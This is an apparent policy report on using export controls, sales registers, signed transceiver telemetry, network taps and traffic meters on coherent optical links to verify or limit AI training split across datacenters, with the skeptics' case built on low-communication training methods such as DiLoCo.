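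The threshold rate has to be per wavelength. A rule based on the rate per module would include millions of modules meant for use inside datacenters, because direct-detect modules reach 800 Gb/s by combining several slower streams of light. The threshold should also refer to the highest rate the hardware can support, because an operator can often raise a transceiver's rate through software.

Symbol rate is closer to a physical limit of the hardware, but a designer can lower it by putting more bits in each symbol. With 64 combinations of amplitude and phase instead of 16, each symbol period carries 12 bits rather than eight, so 800 Gb/s needs about 67 billion symbols per second before error correction is added. The signal can't travel as far, because noise more easily turns one combination into another, but it could still join nearby sites.

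Reach is a poor criterion because it depends on the fiber and amplifiers as well as the transceiver. A threshold of 120 km would exempt the 800ZR modules that could probably carry all of WhiteFiber's 136 Tb/s. An operator could also cover a longer route in stages, regenerating the signal with a pair of ZR modules at each stop.

Total capacity and end use come closer to what regulators care about, but neither can be determined from the product alone. A customs officer can't tell from a module's model number whether it will be the first on a route or the hundredth. US law already has a related end-use rule, which since 2022 has restricted sales of certain chips and computers for supercomputers in China. It defines a supercomputer by the computing power within about 1,200 cubic meters, so two distant datacenters would not count as one machine. A rule on links would need a definition based on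 computers that work together, wherever they are.

The most workable arrangement probably uses a broad technical definition to decide which equipment needs records, and total capacity or end use to decide which sales need permission. An exporter facing a rival state might have to rely more on the technical definition, since it would be less able to verify capacity or end use.

### What the control lists already cover

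The current US Commerce Control List, which sets out items subject to export controls, already includes equipment that uses "coherent optical transmission or coherent optical detection techniques", under code 5A991. BIS controls this equipment only for anti-terrorism reasons, so most sales to China need no license. A sale can still need one because of the buyer, for example if the buyer is a military user or is on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organizations.

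Tightening controls on all of 5A991 would affect far more than coherent equipment. The entry also includes laser transmission equipment that works at wavelengths above 1,000 nanometers and digital transmission equipment that runs faster than 45 megabits per second. Most direct-detect modules for datacenters meet both criteria.

Export controls on the knowledge needed to make coherent equipment were once stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) applied national-security controls to "technology" (technical information such as designs and manufacturing instructions) for developing or producing this equipment, and to equipment specially designed for developing it. A note defined coherent equipment as having receivers that use their own laser as a reference. The bureau could reuse that definition, though it would also cover coherent modules for links of a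 few kilometers.

Both of those coherent entries are now blank and marked "Reserved". The current list still controls, for national-security reasons, technology for systems that space wavelengths less than 100 gigahertz apart. That made sense when closer spacing meant a more advanced system, but faster signals take up more spectrum. Technology solely for the 800ZR standard's 150-gigahertz channels falls outside the control.

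The speed thresholds have also become outdated. The *Commerce Control List* (2001) controlled equipment for developing digital systems faster than 1.5 Gb/s. By 2012, the list had dropped that item and instead controlled technology for systems faster than 120 Gb/s. BIS has since removed that threshold too. A single 800 Gb/s wavelength now carries more than 500 times the 2001 figure, so any new threshold would need frequent revision.

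The lists descend from those of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists, took over much of its work in 1996. In the 2001 list, entry 5A991 already had today's wording on coherent optics. That wording may come from CoCom, since the 45-megabit threshold beside it was low even for 2001.

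The US national-security entries generally follow the Wassenaar list, while codes such as 5A991 are American additions. The blank entries therefore suggest that Wassenaar members no longer control coherent techniques as such. Restoring those controls would require the agreement of every member, including Russia. The United States and several allies have adopted matching national controls outside Wassenaar for other technologies, including quantum computers, and could do the same for coherent equipment.

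### Equipment made abroad

A license requirement on exports from the United States would miss much of the supply, even from American companies. A module that Fabrinet assembles in Thailand for an American vendor can go to an Asian buyer without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule can cover such sales if the makers used specified American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from it. The rule has several versions, each limited to certain buyers, countries or uses. One has applied to Huawei since 2020, but BIS would probably need to write a new version to cover coherent equipment for other Chinese buyers.

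Such a rule would reach furthest if it were based on the DSP. Designers of advanced chips depend on American design software, and foundries use American machines to make the chips. The rule would therefore cover Nokia in Finland as well as Ciena, Cisco and Marvell, and probably also 1Finity, NEC and NTT Innovative Devices in Japan. A foreign laser or amplifier might fall outside the rule if its factory used no relevant American equipment, but the transceiver would still need a DSP.

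To cover a finished module, the rule would have to apply to products that contain such a chip. BIS used that approach for chipmaking equipment in December 2024 and exempted exports from allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. A similar exemption for Finland and Japan would reduce the political difficulty, provided that both countries adopted their own controls.

The rule could also legally apply to Huawei and ZTE when their chips come from a foundry that uses American machines, including one in China. But a foundry that can no longer buy new American machines has less to lose by ignoring the rule. TSMC has far more reason to comply because it still needs American suppliers.

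### Telling AI links from telecom links

The main objection to export controls and licences is that telecom operators buy the same equipment. Cloud providers account for only about a third of optical transport revenue, and they also use their links for backups, video and customer traffic. A slow licensing system could delay repairs and upgrades to ordinary networks while officials looked for a small number of links used for AI training.

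Regulators can learn more about a link's purpose from its route than from its transceivers. Carriers usually drop some wavelengths at towns along the way and add others as traffic grows. A link for AI training is more likely to run all its wavelengths between the same two datacenters and to start with a large capacity. A cloud company's link for other purposes can look the same, so these signs would justify asking questions but not refusing a licence.

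*End-use statements* would be the cheapest safeguard. A carrier would promise not to use the equipment to join AI sites above the cap, or to lease capacity for that purpose, and would face penalties for a false statement. Honest buyers would comply, and prosecutors could use the statements as evidence against the others. But a statement describes the carrier's plans when it orders the equipment, and the carrier may later lease the link to a customer without knowing what the customer will use it for.

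The FCC's undersea-cable rules are meant to control such leases. Akin reports that cable licensees must certify that neither they nor their customers, however far down the chain, will let a company on the Covered List install or manage terminals. Davis Wright Tremaine expected cable owners to respond by writing audit and termination rights into their contracts. INCOMPAS (2026), a telecom trade group, objected that the FCC should not make cable licensees police the companies that own the terminals. Carriers on land would probably object to policing AI companies too, and their objection would be reasonable, because a carrier can't easily tell what its customer's chips are doing.

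Customer lists would let regulators exempt established carriers and examine known AI developers more closely. The lists need to identify who owns each customer, because companies can buy through foreign branches. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the US Commerce Department now applies its licensing requirements for advanced chips to companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere.

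A debate over imports raised the same problem. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceivers, mainly the kind used inside datacenters (*Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say*, 2026). Cignal AI argued that suppliers could easily get around a rule based on the country of manufacture, whereas a listing by company would apply wherever the company built its products. The next month, Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* that the Chinese products had avoided the restrictions.

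A list of sites would work better than a list of companies, because even a good list of companies would miss a new subsidiary or an AI developer hiding behind a carrier. If an agreement already required members to register their AI chips, the authority could require a license for any large coherent link that ended at a site with registered chips. Telephone exchanges and most other carrier buildings would fall outside the system. An operator might try to evade the requirement by ending the coherent link at a nearby carrier building and covering the last few hundred meters with direct-detect modules. Inspectors could look for this by tracing the fibers out of each site with registered chips, which would be much less work than checking every carrier.

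An export control against a rival would have no such register, so officials would have to use satellite images, customs data and other intelligence to infer which sites held the chips. The telecom objection is therefore much more serious for an export control than for a license under an agreement.

*Quantity thresholds* would spare small buyers the paperwork, but a useful training link can also require only a small order. Scher and Thiergart's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 131 gigabytes per second (about 1.05 Tb/s), and two sites that each averaged their own results first would have to exchange roughly that much. If they could do so while the chips kept computing, two 800 Gb/s wavelengths, or four transceivers, would be enough. If the chips had to wait and the operator wanted the exchange to take a tenth as long, the link would need 14 wavelengths and 28 transceivers, which is still fewer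 than many carriers order in a year.

If orders of up to 100 transceivers were exempt, links as large as Internet2's, which has about 144, or WhiteFiber's, which has about 340, would still need a licence. The exemption would cover links that could be adequate for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but developers of larger models, or operators who wanted less delay, would need more capacity.

Any threshold would have to apply to the total between two sites, across all vendors and over several years. Otherwise a buyer could stay below it by placing 50 orders of 10 transceivers each. Vendors cannot see one another's sales, so each would have to report its deliveries to a central register. The register would show where a vendor delivered each transceiver, but not where the buyer later moved it.

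## The case for reporting built into the equipment

A coherent transceiver constantly measures the light it receives, and the operator's software records which port the transceiver is in. These readings could help keep a sales register up to date. If vendors made them hard to falsify, regulators could find out how much capacity joins two sites without refusing or delaying orders.

Reporting also remains useful after leaks that would defeat a denial policy. Once a buyer has diverted enough modules for a link, a denial policy can no longer stop the buyer from building it. Under a reporting rule, the buyer would have to keep those modules hidden for as long as they ran. Carriers would still get their equipment on time, and buyers would have less reason to finance new suppliers. But regulators would need another way to find equipment that doesn't support reporting.

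### What the equipment already measures

Switches and routers manage pluggable modules through the Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS), which the OIF maintains. OIF's *CMIS* (2025) describes a two-wire connection through which the switch reads and writes the module's memory. The memory holds the vendor's name, the part and serial numbers, alarms, and settings such as wavelength and power.

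OIF's *Implementation Agreement for Coherent CMIS* (2025), which supplements CMIS for coherent modules, defines readings including optical power, signal quality, corrected errors and dispersion. It specifies that modules update the real-time readings every second. Operators use these readings to spot a failing link before it drops traffic.

A regulator could use the dispersion reading to check roughly where a module is. The DSP estimates dispersion from the correction it applies, so the reading rises with the length of the fiber. At 17 picoseconds per nanometer per kilometer, a module on WhiteFiber's 83 km link should show about 1,400 picoseconds per nanometer, and one on Internet2's 300 km link about 5,100. If WhiteFiber moved its module to a 40 km route, the reading would fall to about 680. An operator could hide the move by adding a spool of fiber or a device that compensates for dispersion,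 so a matching reading is evidence that the module is on its declared route, but not proof.

Large operators collect such readings with OpenConfig, a set of data models that work across vendors. Its transceiver model (reproduced in Netconf Central, 2024) assigns each optical channel a wavelength and records its power, error rate and operating mode. XRdocs' *Managing OpenZR+ and OIF ZR transceivers on Cisco routers using OpenConfig* shows how Cisco's routers use OpenConfig for ZR and ZR+ modules. Another OpenConfig model covers monitors inside amplifiers and optical switches, which could give regulators a second set of readings from the same fiber.

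| Reading | Where to find it | What it could tell a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, part and serial number | Module | Which unit is in the port |
| Wavelength, line rate and mode | Module or router | Lit capacity |
| Transmitted and received power | Module | Whether light is arriving |
| Dispersion | Module | Approximate fiber length |
| Corrected errors | Module | Whether the link works, and how well |
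| Power at each wavelength | Line system | Which wavelengths the fiber carries |
| Packets and bytes | Switch or router port | How much of the capacity is in use |

Regulators could therefore ask different vendors for much the same data in the same format. They would have to specify which readings they want, because the OIF makes many of the coherent readings optional.

### Lit capacity and use

Most of these readings describe what a link could carry, because a coherent transceiver normally sends at a constant rate whether or not it has any data. If the light stopped between packets, the receiver would lose track of the signal's timing and phase. *A Survey of Green Networking Research* (2010) describes similar behavior in ordinary Ethernet links, which continuously send meaningless traffic when idle to stay synchronized.

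Under the OIF's 800ZR standard, a module must keep the idle codes that arrive from the switch, and it always builds a complete 800 Gb/s frame from eight 100 Gb/s slots. If the operator has not set up a data stream for a slot, the module marks the slot as carrying no customer data and sends it anyway. These markings show how much of the wavelength's capacity the operator has assigned to data streams, but an assigned slot looks equally busy during a training run and when there is little traffic.

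To measure how much a link is used, a regulator needs the packet or byte counters at the switch port, which leave out the idle codes sent when there is no traffic. Coherent CMIS provides for counts of the bits and frames that a module receives, but the bits include idle codes, and the frames are blocks of error-correcting code rather than Ethernet packets, so both totals grow at a steady rate even on an idle link.

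Measuring the amplifiers' electricity use may not help either. *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic*, a 2026 paper, models two ways of running a line system on hollow-core fiber. If the operator fills vacant wavelengths with noise, the amplifiers draw a constant 1,089 watts, so an electricity meter would reveal nothing about activity. If the operator amplifies only active wavelengths, average consumption falls by 22.6 percent and power follows traffic, so a meter could reveal something about activity.

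How much this matters depends on the rule. If a treaty capped the capacity between two sites, inspectors would need to know only the lit capacity, which sets an upper limit on use. If it allowed large links for backups but not for training, they would need to know what the traffic was for, and byte counts give only hints. Training tends to send similar volumes in both directions at regular intervals, while a backup goes mostly one way. An operator could easily hide the pattern by sending dummy data in the gaps. Dummy data can't make a link look smaller than it is, so a cap on capacity or total volume would be harder to evade.

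### Capacity sold by license key

Vendors can also limit how much data their equipment carries. In 2012, Infinera, now part of Nokia, introduced a 500 Gb/s line card with only 100 Gb/s active at first. Converge Digest's *Infinera’s Instant Bandwidth Provisions Capacity in 100G Chunks* explains that operators could unlock the rest through software, 100 Gb/s at a time. Infinera added time-limited licenses in 2015 and later let customers pool licenses and move them around. By then, more than 70 service providers were using the system, Converge Digest reported. Infinera later offered up to 2.4 Tb/s of pre-installed capacity on one card, according to Fibre Systems. Cisco has also sold license keys that raise the capacity of its ONS 15454 optical platform without new hardware.

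Selling capacity this way requires a record of what each device may carry. US patent *11,283,518 B2* (2022) illustrates such a record for a network of Infinera nodes. Its license table lists the customer's account, the device, the capacity and whether the license is in use. When a path fails and the system reroutes the traffic, the software adjusts the licenses to match.

A regulator could add site addresses and a legal cap to such a table. A vendor might then install equipment capable of 57.6 Tb/s but unlock only 10 Tb/s until the regulator approved more. Time-limited licenses could lapse if an operator stopped sending reports. Shutting down a live link over a late report could cut off hospitals or banks that share it, so refusing to unlock more capacity would be a safer penalty.

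Vendors designed these locks to protect revenue. A phone company that broke one would risk a lawsuit and the loss of technical support, neither of which would deter a government trying to evade a treaty. The examples also involve cards in the vendor's own systems, whereas a pluggable module may be installed in another company's switch. The module's maker has no access to it there, so the lock would have to be in the module's firmware.

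### From sales records to signed readings

A reporting scheme could build on the same sales register that licensing needs:

1. *Register each sale.* Vendors would report each delivery, and buyers would have to account for every transceiver, including spares in storage, which have no power and so can't report.
2. *Give each module a signed identity.* The vendor would store a secret key in a protected part of the module and register a matching public key. The authority could use the public key to check that a message came from that module. A serial number isn't enough, because another device could copy it.
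3. *Sign the readings.* The authority would send the module a fresh random number. The module would sign it together with its wavelength, data rate, dispersion and the identity of the module at the far end. An operator could not pass off an old report as new, because it would contain the wrong number.
4. *Compare them with declared links.* The authority would add up the capacity between each pair of sites. It would follow up on modules that had gone silent, connected to an undeclared partner or reported a dispersion that didn't fit the route.
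5. *Inspect.* Inspectors would visit suspicious sites and a random sample of others. They could plug a module into their own reader to check its key, and look for active fibers that no report mentioned.

The computer industry already has a standard for much of the second step, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets one device authenticate another and check its firmware. Hilland and Henning (2025) say in *Updates On SPDM Specifications* that SPDM should work over any type of connection and that open-source code is available for both ends. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

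Optical modules are further behind. In the same month, the OIF (2026) announced a project to secure communication between a module and its switch by adding authentication, encryption and tamper protection to CMIS. A regulator would need the module's signature to stay intact as a report passes through the operator's switch to an outside authority. The operator could withhold or delay a signed report but could not alter it without invalidating the signature.

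Modules would also need a way to exchange identities across the fiber. The 800ZR frame doesn't use some of the overhead fields in the telecom standard it is based on. These fields might have room for the identities, but vendors would have to agree on how to use them.

A valid signature shows which key signed a reading, not that the reading describes a real link. An operator could connect two registered modules through a spool of fiber while unregistered modules carried the actual traffic. A state might also extract the keys by buying a few hundred modules and taking them apart until it found a method that worked. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted an AI chip's private key could fake its location, and the same would apply to a transceiver. Inspection is therefore essential, and the signed readings mainly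 help inspectors decide where to go.

Equipment already in service is another problem, because a firmware update can't give a module a protected place to store a key if the hardware lacks one. Modules that vendors ship before a standard is ready could stay in use for years, so a scheme that began soon would have to rely on sales records and physical counts.

### A test of traffic counters on four GPUs

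Researchers have tried identifying training from traffic volume on a very small scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a working prototype, described in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, in a project that Scher supervised. They rented two computers (nodes), each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, and joined them with a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Monitoring software on each node counted bytes and packets and sent the totals to a database every 15 seconds.

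Traffic between the nodes averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second when the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller model of a different design. It averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less, when they used a trained model to answer text prompts. Image generation reached peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. The researchers proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would allow text and image generation but make training impractically slow. Their alarm also detected training with DiLoCo, a method that requires little communication between nodes.

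Loading a model onto the GPUs exceeded the limit, so a real rule would need exceptions for occasional large transfers. Because traffic was sampled every 15 seconds, an operator could also send bursts between samples, and the alarm would go off only when the total passed 2 gigabytes in an hour.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their monitoring software "trivially spoofable". It runs on the operator's hardware, so the operator controls both the measurements and the reports. They say an average developer could mask violations without much effort, and a state could do it more easily. The same objection applies to packet counters in an operator's switches, which a regulator would need to measure use.

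The prototype tested a link inside a cluster, and its limit of 1 megabyte per second would not work for links between sites. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model from one datacenter to another would take more than 11 days. A single 800 Gb/s wavelength can carry 100,000 times as much. Cloud companies routinely move backups and customer data between sites, so a limit on those links would have to be far higher, and regulators would need measurements from real links to set it. The experiment is better evidence that traffic volume can distinguish training from inference on chips that have no other reason to exchange data than it is for any particular limit between sites.

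### Taps and meters

Regulators could avoid relying on the operator's counters by installing their own equipment on the link. A network tap copies the traffic on a fiber or cable without interrupting it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, proposes taps that record only message headers and hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the contents. The operator keeps the contents and can produce any part that regulators later ask to check, and the hash will reveal any change.

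The operator in this design doesn't have to trust the tap, because the operator can put an optical splitter on its output and see every bit sent to the verifier. Cankaya also wants the tap to be simple enough for both sides to inspect, with a separate computer handling the complicated checks. Unlike a byte counter, a tap could help show whether traffic matched the work the operator declared.

Cankaya estimates that taps on traffic between a datacenter and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the datacenter's cost, while taps on its internal network would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The first estimate assumes that relatively little data crosses the datacenter's edge. A link for joint training carries the kind of traffic that normally stays inside, so tapping it would probably cost more.

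Pluggable coherent modules, such as ZR modules, make links harder to tap. With a transponder, a verifier can split the short fiber between the switch and the transponder shelf and read the traffic with ordinary direct-detect receivers. With a ZR module, there is no such fiber, so the tap needs a coherent receiver for every wavelength in each direction. Tapping Internet2's 57.6 Tb/s link would take 144 receivers, as many as the link itself has. Regulators would have to buy them from vendors that already can't meet demand.

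Encryption limits what the tap could read. In June 2026, the OIF (2026) announced work on encryption inside 1.6 Tb/s pluggable modules using MACsec, a protocol that encrypts each Ethernet packet. Someone tapping the line could probably still count the packets, but could not match their contents to declared work without the operator's keys.

A meter is simpler because it never examines the contents of the traffic. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes devices that would limit each group of 72 GPUs to an average of 1 Gb/s in each direction, and a router that would assign users' requests to groups at random. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's biggest under these restrictions would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis, and the company has not yet built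 the system or tested it against attack.

Lucid Computing also suggests that two parties could install their own devices in series. On a link between sites, an American meter and a Chinese one could measure the same traffic, and each government would trust its own. The meters would work with any vendor's optics, including modules already in service.

Taps and meters would therefore reduce the need for reporting inside the transceiver, but inspectors would still need sales records, because they can install a meter only on a link they know about. Vendors may be more useful for finding links than for measuring them.

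### Secrecy and foreign equipment

AI companies would have good reason to object to detailed traffic reports. The adjustments that copies of a model exchange at each training step typically take two bytes per parameter. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate 1.342 terabytes per step. A competitor with second-by-second traffic counts could divide the number of bytes in each burst by two to estimate the number of parameters. The competitor could also use the time between bursts to estimate how fast the training was going.

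Daily totals, or a signed statement that traffic had stayed below a cap, would reveal much less. Lit capacity would reveal the least about the model, but it would still show competitors where a company was expanding. Governments would worry too, because a list of the fibers between a country's AI sites would help anyone planning to cut them.

They would also suspect that foreign equipment able to report could do other things, such as shut down on command. The United States keeps Huawei and ZTE out of its networks for similar reasons, and Chinese officials have raised similar concerns about American hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after US lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported AI chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors. No law required tracking at the time, so the proposal alone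 was enough to cause suspicion.

China would therefore be unlikely to accept reporting as a condition of buying Western optics. It could buy from Huawei, or install the Western modules and block their reports, because these have to leave through the operator's network. A vendor could respond by letting time-limited licenses expire, but that would confirm the fear that foreign suppliers could switch off Chinese networks. Reporting would be much easier to introduce within the United States, where the government has authority over both the vendors and their largest customers.

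An agreement that included China could make the equipment less threatening. Modules could store their signed readings for inspectors to collect on site, so nothing would have to leave the building over a network. Both sides could review the firmware, and SPDM could confirm that a module was running the approved version. Neither measure would rule out a hidden function in the chip itself, so each country would probably want to use its own vendors at home. The other side would then doubt the readings, since a government could order its vendors to build modules that signed false ones. Paired meters would reduce that doubt, but only if both governments let foreign inspectors into their datacenters. Governments willing to do that could start by having the inspectors count transceivers, without waiting for new hardware.

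## The case that controls on this equipment would not bind

Counting transceivers, or refusing to sell them, limits AI training only if operators need many of them. Skeptics think that a very large training run is possible with only a handful, and that with newer training methods it may not need dedicated coherent equipment.

### The arithmetic for one model

Suppose two sites train a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1, and each site holds a full copy. After every step, each site sends the other its gradients (its proposed changes to the parameters), which at two bytes per parameter come to 1.34 terabytes, or 10.7 terabits. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites spread the exchange over the whole step, traffic averages about 1.1 Tb/s in each direction. Two 800 Gb/s wavelengths, which need four transceivers in total, are enough to carry it.

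If the sites exchange updates only once every 500 steps (every 83 minutes), the average data rate falls to about 2 Gb/s, which is slower than internet connections a business can buy. The data might still pass through a carrier's coherent equipment, but it would be a tiny part of the carrier's traffic, and the AI developer would not have to order any transceivers.

More generally, each site sends an average of

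16 × P × 2(N − 1)/N ÷ (T × H) bits per second,

where P is the number of parameters, N the number of sites, T the seconds per step and H the number of steps between exchanges. The factor for the number of sites is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never quite reaches 2, so adding sites matters less than changing the other numbers. Eight sites that exchanged gradients at every step would each send 1.9 Tb/s. Doubling the step time halves the rate.

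The table gives the average in each direction between two sites, with 10-second steps.

| Parameters | Exchange every step | Every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 0.65 Tb/s | 22 Gb/s | 1.3 Gb/s |
| 671 billion | 1.1 Tb/s | 36 Gb/s | 2.1 Gb/s |
| 2 trillion | 3.2 Tb/s | 107 Gb/s | 6.4 Gb/s |
| 10 trillion | 16 Tb/s | 533 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| 72 trillion | 115 Tb/s | 3.8 Tb/s | 230 Gb/s |

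These averages leave out packet headers and retransmissions, and they assume that the sites work at the same speed and that each holds a complete copy of the model. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) describes runs at Meta in which each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, so parameters as well as gradients cross between buildings. It also describes an alternative that keeps a full copy in each building and sends only gradients between them.

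The most important assumption is that the chips keep computing while the data travels. A site can start sending the gradients for a model's last layers while it is still calculating those for earlier layers, but the chips still wait some of the time. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates this effect for a 671-billion-parameter model with 20-second steps. With an exchange at every step, the chips needed 324 Gb/s to stay busy half the time and more than 1,000 Gb/s to stay busy 99 percent of the time. With an exchange every 300 steps, they needed 1.7 Gb/s for half the time, 28 Gb/s for 95 percent and 127 Gb/s for 99 percent. An operator who wants to minimize idle time might therefore want up to 70 times the average rate, which is still less than a sixth of one 800 Gb/s wavelength.

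### Twenty-three sites and 72 trillion parameters

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a far higher figure. It describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites near American gas power plants, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes just under 5 seconds. Epoch AI limited the exchange of data between sites to 5 percent of that time, in case none of it overlapped with computing. Each link then needs 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction, over 100 times the capacity of Internet2's link.

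Only the first row of the next table uses that assumption. The other rows keep the same model and step time but spread the exchange out. On a ring, each link carries roughly one copy of the gradients in each direction per exchange.

| Exchange | Rate per link, each way | 800 Gb/s wavelengths per link | Transceivers on all 23 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, in about 0.2 seconds | 6,000 Tb/s | 7,500 | 345,000 |
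| Every step, over the whole step | 240 Tb/s | 300 | 13,800 |
| Every 30 steps, over the whole interval | 8 Tb/s | 10 | 460 |
| Every 500 steps, over the whole interval | 0.48 Tb/s | 1 | 46 |

Cignal AI expected the whole industry to ship about 200,000 transceivers of the 800 Gb/s ZR family in 2026. A network like the one in the first row would need far more than that. Vendors would almost certainly notice such an order, and a government could stop the network by blocking it. But the network in the last row would need only 46 transceivers, which would fit in a suitcase.

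Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the datacenters. That covers fiber and switches but not transceivers, which would add $1.7 billion at an assumed price of $5,000 each. Its separate allowance for amplifiers also looks low, at no more than about $330 each if every fiber pair has one for each direction every 80 km. But even several billion dollars would be small next to the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the datacenters, or the $150 billion for the computers inside them.

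The study treats pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as the hardest case. But Epoch AI expects much of the computing to go to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the results. This work is easier to divide among sites. A site that only produces attempts occasionally needs a fresh copy of the model, and copying a 671-billion-parameter model at 10 Gb/s takes 18 minutes.

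### Training with fewer exchanges

The less frequent exchanges in both tables depend on low-communication training, in which groups of chips work separately and exchange updates only occasionally. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each group trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The groups average these changes and apply the result to a shared model, with momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every group then starts again from the shared model. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

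Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 10 billion parameters, with groups exchanging updates every 30 steps. They measured loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two groups had a loss 0.19 percent lower than ordinary training, and with four groups 0.29 percent higher. They tested eight groups only on smaller models, where DiLoCo's excess loss fell steadily from 3.9 percent at 35 million parameters to 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion.

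Based on their fitted curve for ordinary training, making up the 0.29 percent penalty would take roughly 6 percent more computing, and making up the 1.1 percent penalty would take roughly 26 percent more. Four sites, each just under a legal cap, could therefore do the work of about 3.8 sites in one place, and eight could do the work of more than six. If those penalties held for large models, slow links would do little to stop a developer from getting around the cap by splitting training across sites.

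Later work cuts the traffic further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) split the model into 24 fragments and sent one at each step while training continued. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched conventionally trained ones on standard tests, though 16 groups did slightly worse in trials with a smaller model. Sending four bits per value instead of 16 raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but sending two bits ruined the model, raising the loss by 32 percent.

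The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a blog post about the work, reports that the connections between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s and that training went more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have on the same connections. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how DiLoCo would fare against conventional training on a good network. But the skeptics need only the result that training worked over a few gigabits per second.

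Other teams have trained larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a low-communication method and its use on a model of 107 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that anyone with suitable hardware could join. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with up to 20 groups contributing at a time, most with eight GPUs. Each group trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. It did worse on several tests of common sense. The two models learned from different data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

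Lidin and colleagues say that each group stayed within 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The real connections were probably faster, because this doesn't fit well with their other figures. Their compression settings imply about 2 gigabytes per update, which would take more than two minutes to send at the stated speeds, and downloading 19 others would take about ten. But even at ten times those speeds, each group would have needed only 5 gigabits per second.

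The run was also small, using about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI attributes to xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather as much computing as the leading companies this decade. They struggle to recruit enough chips, but an operator that already owns several large datacenters does not have that problem.

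An interval of 500 steps is harder to defend than one of 30. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that, for a small language model trained on two machines, perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from loss) rose from 34.13 in ordinary training to 35.35 with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.37 with one every 512. On the curve from Charles and colleagues, closing the gap between ordinary training and the 512-step interval would take very roughly 45 percent more computing. They also found that loss rose with the interval, though less in larger models.

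The skeptics don't need 500 steps, however. For the 671-billion-parameter model, an exchange every 30 steps at four bits per value averages 9 Gb/s, and the published experiments support both choices much better than they support 500 steps. The main weakness of these experiments is that most of the controlled comparisons stop at about 10 billion parameters. The one in *DiLoCoX* reaches 107 billion, less than a sixth of 671 billion. In the skeptics' favor, the penalty shrank as models grew, at least in the range that Charles and colleagues tested.

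Operators who prefer to exchange updates at every step could also send fewer bits. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over a 1,000 km coherent link. One wavelength carried 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or 158 billion five-bit values. An update for the 671-billion-parameter model would take 13 seconds at 16 bits per value and about 4 seconds at five bits. At five bits, a single wavelength could therefore keep up with 10-second steps. In Reddy's tests, five bits were enough and missing 2 percent of the exchanges did little harm, but the model had only 22,000 parameters.

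### Equipment that is easy to replace

When a run needs only a few wavelengths, an operator has many ways to get them. A maker of standard ZR modules has much less power to delay a link by refusing to sell than a vendor of proprietary transponders does. The OIF published 400ZR, the first of the ZR standards, in 2020. In Cignal AI's *OIF Releases 800ZR Coherent Interface Implementation Agreement* (2024), the firm's analyst Scott Wilkinson calls 400ZR and its derivatives "by far the most successful coherent technology of all time".

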